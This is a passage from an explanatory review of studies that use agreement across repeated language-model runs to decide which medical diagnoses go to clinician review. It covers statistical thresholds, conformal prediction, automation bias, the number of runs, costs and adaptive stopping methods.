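When the system accepted half of the cross-specialty cases, its accuracy on them was only 55.5% with one run. With five runs it was 63.1%, based on the 225 cases in which all five finished normally. All five runs were wrong in 31 of those 225 cases, and in 23 they gave five different wrong diagnoses. One patient had tuberculosis of the central nervous system. Three runs found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid, but one diagnosed Lyme disease, one an autoimmune inflammation and one a tapeworm infection. The other two never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke.

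Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak diagnostic reasoning outside common conditions, which led its runs to different wrong diagnoses. But that doesn't fully explain the low accuracy on accepted cases, because a case with five different diagnoses has strong disagreement and should go to a clinician. Based on the published percentages, about 40 of the accepted cases were wrong, more than the 31 cases that every run missed. So in some of the wrong accepted cases, at least one run was right but the others outvoted it.

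Using a better agent improved accuracy more than repeating runs did. With a 27-billion-parameter model conducting the consultations, single-run accuracy on accepted cases rose to 81.0%, and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it rose to 86.1%. Both were far below the study's 95% target, even when the hospital accepted only the top 20% of cases.

In the liver cancer cases, the model read a finished record and named the single most likely diagnosis, without a list of options. Each patient had either hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form, or intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, a rarer cancer of the bile ducts. With the complete record, accuracy was 98.9% on the half of cases the system accepted. It fell to 94.5% when the team removed the radiologists' written conclusions and to 84.6% when they removed the full imaging reports. Repeated runs did not prevent this drop, because the model read the same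 incomplete record each time and often reached the same wrong diagnosis.

The good result with the complete record is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 181 patients, 156 had hepatocellular carcinoma, so giving everyone that diagnosis would have been right 86% of the time. All the cases the system accepted were among these 156. A simple program that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms was as accurate overall as the model. When the team added patients until more than a third had the rarer cancer, accuracy on accepted cases fell to 88.3%, even with complete records.

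There are other reasons for caution. One of the two lead authors, who ran the experiments and the statistical analysis, works for Mindray, a medical device maker. According to the paper, the company did not fund or influence the study. The team publicly registered its methods only after completing the main analyses. Qwen3.5-4B also graded its own diagnoses against the reference answers, although a larger model gave the same grade in 99.5% of the acute cases.

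### How many errors are too many?

To assign a tier, the hospital needs a calibration set, a sample of its own past cases with known diagnoses. Qiu and colleagues used 300 cases each for acute care and abdominal pain. They ranked each set by score and put the threshold at the middle, so that it accepted 150 cases. After launch, the system compares each new patient's score with this fixed threshold, so the share it accepts can drift from 50%.

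The target was an accepted accuracy of at least 95%. Reaching 95% in the sample isn't enough, because the sample may have been lucky. The study therefore required the lower end of a confidence range, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound, to reach 95%. If *m* is the number of accepted cases, *p* the share of them that are correct and *z* = 1.645, the bound is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

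With three errors in 150 cases, *p* is 0.98. The numerator is 0.980 + 0.009 − 0.021 = 0.968 and the denominator is 1.018, so the bound is 95.1% and the tier passes. With four errors, *p* is 0.973 and the bound is 94.2%, so the tier fails even though its observed accuracy is above 97%.

| Accepted calibration cases | Most errors allowed for a 95% target |
|---|---|
| 51 or fewer | None can pass |
| 52 | 0 |
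| 60 | 0 |
| 150 | 3 |

Raising the target to 98% would allow no errors in 150 accepted cases. When the team tried this, the rule deferred every case in about 85% of the acute-care simulations and 88% of the abdominal pain simulations.

To test the rule's reliability, they randomly split each cohort into calibration and test cases 200 times. A split was a false pass if the rule approved a tier but accuracy on the accepted test cases was below the target.

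| Cohort | Single-run tier approved | Full deferral | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care | 98.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Abdominal pain | 17.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Cross-specialty (target lowered to 90%) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, complete record | 28.0% | 72.0% | 0% |

Nearly all the remaining simulations used the five-run tier, including 82% of those for abdominal pain. The liver cohort usually failed because its calibration set had only 60 accepted cases, so a single error lowered the bound to 92.9%.

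These simulations reused the same patients many times, so they are not 200 independent tests. The rule also gives each type of case two chances to pass, first with one run and then with five, which could raise the chance of a wrong approval from 5% to as much as 10%. Qiu and colleagues found that trying many thresholds and keeping the one that accepted the most cases made the rule miss its target on the test cases much more often, because the chosen threshold fitted chance features of the calibration set.

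### Certifying unanimous answers

A rule can also treat unanimous answers as a separate group. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system in which the small model Qwen3-8B answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and tries again. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed on the first attempt for 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them. A rule that accepted all of these unanimous answers would be right 86.6% of the time.

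To separate the right answers from the wrong ones in this group, the program searches for documents that contradict each answer and asks the model eight more times with those documents in view. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. The program then computes a score from the share of new answers that match the original and a measure of how well the eight original explanations support one another. On MedQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.685, while vote share could not separate these answers at all.

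The team then used a statistical test, similar in purpose to the Wilson bound, to find a threshold that kept errors among the accepted answers below 15%. The rule accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. If it were applied to all 746 questions, clinicians would review about 333 answers to catch about 63 of the 100 errors. That is a heavy workload for lowering the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%, which would still be too high for many clinical decisions.

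When the team set a single threshold for all questions in the usual way, aiming for a 10% error rate, the actual rate was 15.7%. This happened because unanimous and disputed answers had different error rates and needed different scores. When the team pooled calibration cases from two exams, no threshold passed the test. A hospital that combines cases from very different departments could face the same problem.

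### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers call this a coverage guarantee, where "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases accepted without review.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses and has run the model ten times on each. For each case, the hospital calculates one minus the share of runs that gave the right diagnosis. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that number is 0.75, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis that appears in at least 25% of that patient's runs. For the chest-pain patient, the set would include pulmonary embolism (60%) and pneumonia (30%) but not pericarditis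 (10%).

The guarantee assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, as they would be if all were drawn at random from one pool. A new scanner, a flu season or a model update can break this assumption. The method doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for the cases a review rule accepts. A natural rule is to accept a case when the set contains one diagnosis and call a clinician when it contains more. Suppose 80 of 100 patients get large sets that always include the right diagnosis, and the other 20 get a single diagnosis that is right for only ten of them. Ninety of the 100 sets contain the right diagnosis, so the guarantee holds, but half of the accepted cases are wrong. The Wilson rule is more useful here because it directly measures errors among the accepted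 cases.

*Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, on medical exam questions with four options. It ran each question 20 times on four small models, two from the Llama-3.2 family and two from Qwen2.5. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the average set contained all four options in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A set of all four always includes the right answer but gives a doctor no information. On MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-3B's sets averaged about one option only when the allowed error rate was raised to 50%.

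Stable errors probably explain the full sets. If the right option appears in none of the 20 runs for more than 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold reaches its maximum, and the method has to include options that no run chose.

The paper states that its method consistently achieved the chosen error rates, but its results conflict with this. At an allowed error rate of 10% on MedMCQA, the two Llama models' answer sets left out the right answer 13% to 20% of the time. The paper also reports that Llama-3.2-3B's sets contained an average of four options at that rate. Since each question has only four options, every set would have to include the right answer. At least one of these results is therefore likely to be wrong.

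### What the clinician sees

Review helps only if clinicians correct the model's errors. In the 1,000-case example, suppose clinicians correct 70 of the 90 flagged errors and wrongly change 10 of the 170 flagged correct answers. The final decisions then include 90 errors: 60 that nobody reviewed, 20 that the clinicians missed and 10 that they introduced. Accuracy is 91%. If seeing the model's diagnosis influences the clinicians and they correct only 50 of the flagged errors, accuracy falls to 89%.

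Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomized trial from 2026 in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult it.

Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the model's diagnosis and reasoning by default from the reviewing clinician, who would see the history, the test results and a warning that the case is unreliable. The argument is strongest for flagged cases because they contain most of the errors. In the acute-care cohort, 31% of the cases sent to review had a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1% of the accepted ones.

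But the other 69% had a correct diagnosis, which the clinician would have to reach again without help. Hiding the model's answers also hides why the case was flagged. A doctor who sees that six runs gave embolism and three gave pneumonia can look for the finding that separates the two. Wang, Wang and Yang give the clinician the record of the disagreement and the documents that challenged the answer. Neither team tested its design with clinicians. A hospital could combine the two designs by asking the clinician to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answers.

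Reviewers also disagree with one another, particularly when information is missing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of AI answers to health questions. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A reviewer who can question the patient or order a test may therefore be much more useful than one who can only reread the notes.

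Some decisions need a clinician even when the runs agree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two courses of action in cases with competing values, ten times per case at temperature 1. For 11 of the models, the median entropy of the ten decisions was zero. Physicians were often divided on such cases, with a median entropy of 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 72% to 28%. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most. A hospital would have to list such decisions in advance and send them to a clinician regardless of the disagreement score.

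### Mistakes in testing a review rule

Mistakes in testing can make a review rule look effective when it is of little use. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe several from their own experiments in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The questions were mathematics and trivia, and no clinician was involved, but the same mistakes can occur in medicine.

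An evaluation has to specify what the flag should predict. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting that a small model was wrong, but only 0.73 for predicting that the small model was wrong and a larger one was right. A flag is useful only in the second situation. Likewise, sending a case to a clinician who would make the same mistake adds work without preventing the error.

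A disagreement score should also beat a simple estimate of difficulty. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two tests, but a rule that only counted digits and operations in the question reached 0.84 and 0.83. On the school mathematics problems, semantic entropy beat the difficulty estimate by 0.87 to 0.65, so it added information there. In medicine, a comparable check would be a rule based on the type of question. Such a rule would have produced most of the improvement in the radiology filtering study.

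Another check is to compare the rule with sending every case onward. On the arithmetic problems, choosing perfectly when to use the larger model would have raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points over always using it. The clinical equivalent of always using the larger model is having clinicians review every case. If the model is right and the clinician wrong in only 2% of cases, no review rule can improve accuracy by more than two percentage points over full review, so the main benefit of a rule has to be the time it saves.

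Small tests can be misleading. In a pilot with 15 questions, token probability predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.86. With 96 questions, the AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing. Sampling new answers to the same 96 questions changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

Default thresholds can also lead to poor decisions. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a method that looked up similar past questions and passed a question on when its score exceeded the default of 0.5. Its decisions were right for 73% of questions, but never passing any on would have been right for 80%.

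### Use with real patients

None of these studies applied a review rule to patients during their care. Qiu and colleagues used past records and did not measure clinicians' time. Wang, Wang and Yang describe a prospective evaluation with clinicians as their next step. A limited search of preprints found no prospective trial or live deployment of a rule based on disagreement between runs, though medical journals, trial registries or hospital announcements may report such trials or deployments.

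A hospital using such a rule would need to keep checking the cases it accepts. Clinicians see only the flagged cases, so errors among the accepted ones can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 1,000-case example, a random check of 50 accepted answers would find about four errors on average. If a later check found ten, the hospital would have reason to suspect that its patients or the model had changed. It could then return to reviewing every case until it had set a new threshold.

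## How many runs are needed, and what do they cost?

Ten runs are a reasonable starting point for measuring disagreement, judging by the few studies that varied the number. Three to five runs are often enough to find a model's most common answer, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the model would repeat it. Ten runs need about ten times as much computing as one, though the computing can still cost less than the clinicians' time spent on flagged cases.

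### How precise are a few runs?

*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises clinicians to submit a prompt three to five times, take the majority answer, and check it against guidelines and their own judgement. In its example, a model rates a 75-year-old woman with heart failure as having a low, moderate or high risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. The model rates the risk as high in four of five runs, which the paper says increases confidence in the assessment.

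If four of five runs rate the risk as high, the doctor still knows little about how often the model would give that rating. Over thousands of runs of the same prompt, the share rating the risk as high could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. At 38%, "high" might not be the model's most common answer. The range is the 95% Wilson interval, calculated with the same method as the bound that Qiu and colleagues used to approve a review rule.

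| Number of runs | Plausible true share if 80% of runs agree | Plausible true share if all runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 57% to 100% |
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |

Precision improves slowly with more runs. Going from five runs to 20 narrows the first interval from almost 60 percentage points to about 34, and estimating a share near 80% to within ten points either way takes roughly 60 runs. These intervals describe the model's behaviour, not the patient's chance of readmission, and a consensus may reflect the model's bias, according to the tutorial.

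A small number of runs also tends to make a model's answers look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model gives each of two diagnoses half the time. Five runs can't split evenly, so the more common diagnosis always gets at least 60% of the votes, and it gets 69% on average. With 20 runs, the average falls to 59%.

Semantic entropy has a similar bias because a few runs often miss the rarer answers. If the chest-pain patient's six-three-one split matched the model's true probabilities, the true entropy would be 0.90 nats, but discrete semantic entropy would average 0.67 with five runs and 0.78 with ten. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that missing rarer answers makes the usual estimates too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* proposes correcting this by estimating how many different meanings the model could produce, including those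 that have not yet appeared.

This bias matters less for a review rule if every case gets the same number of runs, because the hospital then sets its threshold on scores that share the bias. It matters more if some cases get three runs and others ten.

### What happened when researchers varied the number

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs. Extra runs hardly changed the accuracy of the majority vote. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's majority vote was correct in 49 of the 94 cases with 5 runs and in 52 with 10, 15 or 20. For the other three models, the number of correct votes changed by no more than two between 5 and 20 runs.

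The extra runs improved the disagreement scores more, at least in one model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.35 with five runs to just over 0.5 with 15, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together. For GPT-5's entropy score, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. GPT-4o's agreement had no significant correlation with correctness at any number of runs, so more sampling would probably not have made it useful.

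The researchers concluded that about ten runs were enough to stabilise the results. The study used only 94 cases, so some of Gemini's improvement could be due to chance. The cases were also multiple-choice, and free-text answers may need more runs because they can differ in more ways.

Outside medicine, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested three models on four sets of trivia, general knowledge and arithmetic questions. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy was 0.68 with two runs and 0.76 with five. With two runs, the score has only two possible values, because the answers either match or differ.

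A hospital that only wants the majority answer may need fewer runs as models improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that if a model solves 98% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt, one run is effectively enough for most of them. This argument concerns accuracy and doesn't settle whether a few extra runs could help identify the 2% that the model gets wrong.

### Computing, waiting and clinician time

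Most commercial services charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose, for illustration, that a service charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each run uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs $0.012 + $0.020 = $0.032. Ten runs on each of 1,000 cases cost $320, compared with $32 for one run on each. A hospital can redo this calculation with its provider's current prices.

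Two other expenses can raise this total considerably. The first is hidden reasoning, the text that some models write before the visible answer, which providers commonly charge for as output. If each run includes 5,000 hidden tokens, the cost per run rises to $0.132 and the total for 1,000 cases to $1,320.

The second cost is clustering free-text answers. The program checks each pair it compares for entailment in both directions, so each comparison takes two tests. If ten answers all mean the same, it makes nine comparisons, or 18 tests. If all ten differ, it may need 90 tests. With 250 input tokens and five output tokens per test, clustering 1,000 cases at the same prices would cost between about $20 and $100. Comparing complete 1,000-token answers could cost about $750, more than twice the price of the original runs without hidden reasoning. A hospital can avoid most of this cost by comparing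 only the final diagnoses or by using a smaller model for the comparisons.

Waiting time need not rise with the number of runs. If a service accepts ten requests at once, the doctor waits only for the slowest. In the ultrasound study, the processing times of ten GPT-5 runs added up to about 16 minutes per case, but a single run took 71 seconds on average. A larger set of runs is still more likely to include a very slow one. A time limit would cap the wait, but it could bias the vote if the model tends to reason longer before some answers than others.

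A hospital with one local machine may not be able to do all the runs in parallel. If the machine handles one request at a time and each takes 40 seconds, the doctor waits almost seven minutes for ten runs. A thousand cases would occupy the machine for 111 hours, compared with 11 hours for one run per case. That may be acceptable for reports processed over several nights, but not for an emergency department. A machine that can process several requests at once would take less time, up to the limits of its memory and processor.

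For the acute cases of Qiu and colleagues, running the whole consultation five times required five times as many consultations per correctly accepted diagnosis as running it once, with about the same accuracy. The patient was simulated, so the repeats took only more computing. A real patient would have to answer the questions again, and might answer them differently the fifth time.

Clinician time can cost more than the computing. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, reviewing the 260 flagged cases at five minutes each takes about 22 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs roughly $2,200, nearly seven times the $320 for the runs.

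The 260 reviews covered 90 of the model's errors. Finding 90 errors by reviewing cases at random would take about 600 reviews, or 50 hours, so the nine extra runs per case save about 28 hours of review time for $288.

Repeated sampling is harder to justify when the alternative is a score from a single run, such as token probability. If token probability could find the same 90 errors in 300 reviews, the nine extra runs would save only 40 reviews, or a little over three clinician hours, at a cost of about $86 per hour saved. With 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens per run, the cost would be more than $350 per hour saved, and the single-run score would probably be the better choice.

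### Stopping early

Adaptive stopping reduces the average number of runs by sampling more only when the first answers leave doubt. For example, a program could run the model three times and add seven more runs only if the answers differ. If the first three answers agree in 70% of cases, the average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 runs per case. At the prices above, without hidden reasoning or clustering, 1,000 cases would cost $163 instead of the $320 for ten runs per case.

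The assumption of 70% is realistic for some medical tasks. The five systems that repeated hospital cases in CliniCARE-Bench gave three matching verdicts in 69% to 80% of cases. But the share depends on settings such as temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* tested the small medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B ten times on each MedQA question. The model answered 88% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3 and 60% at 0.7.

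The task also affects how often extra work is needed. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in medical text and uses arbitration when its agents don't reach a consensus. When the task was to detect whether a text contained an error, 12% of predictions needed arbitration with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 20% with GPT-4o-mini. When the task was to locate the error, the figures rose to 32% and 38%, so a budget based on the first task would be too small for the second.

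The danger of stopping after three runs is that they often agree by luck. The table shows how often this happens on a question with two possible answers:

| How the model's answers truly divide | 3 runs all agree | 5 runs all agree | 10 runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 70:30 | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 90:10 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99:1 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If 100 cases each have a true 70:30 split, ten runs show some disagreement in about 97 of them. The three-run rule stops early in 37 and records them as unanimous. In about three of those 37, all three runs give the less common answer. Adaptive stopping therefore does limited harm to the vote, but it can hide many of the uncertain cases that a hospital wants clinicians to see.

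*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more flexible rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each run, the program counts the votes for the two most common answers, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and estimates the probability that the model really does give the leading answer more often than the other. It assumes at the start that every possible split between the two answers is equally likely. Given the votes, the leading answer's share then follows a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1, and the probability is the part of that distribution above one half. The program stops when this probability exceeds 0.95.

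When all runs agree, the probability is 1 − 0.5^(*n*+1), where *n* is the number of runs. It is 0.94 after three runs and 0.97 after four, so the program stops after four. A six-to-one split gives 0.96, which is also enough to stop. The four-to-one result in the clinician tutorial gives only 0.89, so the program would do another run. For the chest-pain patient, ten runs gave six votes for embolism and three for pneumonia. The probability is 0.83, so sampling would continue.

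Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule with three now-dated models on 17 sets of non-medical reasoning and programming questions. On average, the rule used 3.3 times fewer runs than a fixed number, usually 40, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The largest saving was 7.9-fold, on true-or-false logic questions. With GPT-3.5, the rule still used an average of ten runs per question, so a hospital that already uses ten would save much less.

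The researchers measured accuracy but did not test whether the remaining disagreement still predicted errors. The stopping rule is designed to find the most common answer, so with enough votes it treats a steady 80:20 split as settled, although a clinician may still want to know about the 20%. They also expect the method to fail wherever ordinary majority voting fails, including when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, since four matching answers end the sampling whether or not they are correct.

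Later methods use more than vote counts. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers with the model's confidence in each one and stops when a single answer has enough support. On five reasoning benchmarks, it reduced the average number of runs from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of a full vote. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between runs that reason in words and runs that write a small computer program to calculate the answer. If the two kinds of run agree, the system can stop very early. This might help with dose calculations, but a program can't calculate most diagnoses.

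Checking after every run also makes the program more likely to stop on a random streak. If a model's answers divide 60:40, the first four runs all give the less common answer 2.6% of the time, and later checks add to that risk. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer stopping rules whose statistical guarantees hold however often the program checks.

A hospital with a fixed budget can also divide its runs unevenly, giving more to uncertain cases. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that gives more samples to the most uncertain questions. A radiology department that processes 1,000 reports overnight could set aside 5,000 runs, give every report three, and use most of the remaining 2,000 on reports where the first three answers differed. It should use the rest on randomly chosen reports where the answers matched, to measure how often further runs disagree.

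### Getting more information from each run

The Bayesian method of Ciosek and colleagues estimates semantic entropy more accurately from a small number of runs. If two runs on the chest-pain patient both give embolism, discrete semantic entropy is 0, the same as after 100 matching runs. The Bayesian method instead averages the entropy over every way the model's probability could be divided among the possible meanings, giving more weight to divisions that better fit the observed answers. If there are two possible diagnoses and all divisions start out equally likely, the estimate is 0.46 nats after two matching runs and 0.25 after ten.

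The method can also use token probabilities. If the model gives the exact text "pulmonary embolism" a probability of 0.9, all other diagnoses together can have at most 0.1, so one run is enough to show that the entropy is low. This probably helps less with long answers, because any exact wording of a long answer has a very small probability.

With two runs, the Bayesian method had an average AUROC of 0.75 across the 12 combinations, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five runs, the averages were closer, at 0.78 and 0.76. The method can also add runs for questions where its estimate is still uncertain. Ciosek and colleagues report that it needed 59% as many runs as the original methods to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten.

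None of the four question sets was medical, and the models were fairly small (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B). The method also needs sample questions (the team used 200 per set) to estimate how many different meanings to expect. A hospital would have to repeat this step with its own cases, because a request for a treatment plan can produce many more meanings than a trivia question. The hospital wouldn't need to know the right answers to do this.

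Semantic entropy probes go further and need only one run. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answers to a question would vary:

1. The model answers a training question once, and the program saves the activations at one point in the text.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1.
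3. The program computes the semantic entropy of those ten answers and labels it high or low.
4. The classifier learns which patterns of activations go with high entropy.

After training, the classifier uses the activations from a single answer to estimate the probability that the entropy is high. It can also do this before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy. Training takes many runs, but nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. Like counting words in a model's reasoning, running the classifier adds almost no computation for each new case.

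Semantic entropy computed from ten runs detected errors better than the probes did. The probes performed about as well as classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers on familiar kinds of question, and outperformed them on new kinds by about 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, all now dated.

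Unlike Adaptive-Consistency and the Bayesian method, the probes have been tested on biomedical questions, from the BioASQ set, one of the four used. But the test included no patient cases. Kossen and colleagues also suspect that the probe for Llama 2 7B predicted entropy so well on BioASQ partly because it recognised yes-or-no questions, which are common in that set and usually have low entropy because only two answers are possible. A probe in a hospital could rely on a similar shortcut. For example, it could learn that questions about laboratory values usually have low entropy, and fail to detect an unusual value that makes the model's answers vary.

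Even a perfect probe would miss stable errors, because the semantic entropy it predicts misses them too. The probe needs the model's internal activations, so it mainly suits open models on a hospital's own computers. A hospital with one slow local machine would gain the most, but would first have to compare the probe with a ten-run score on its own cases.
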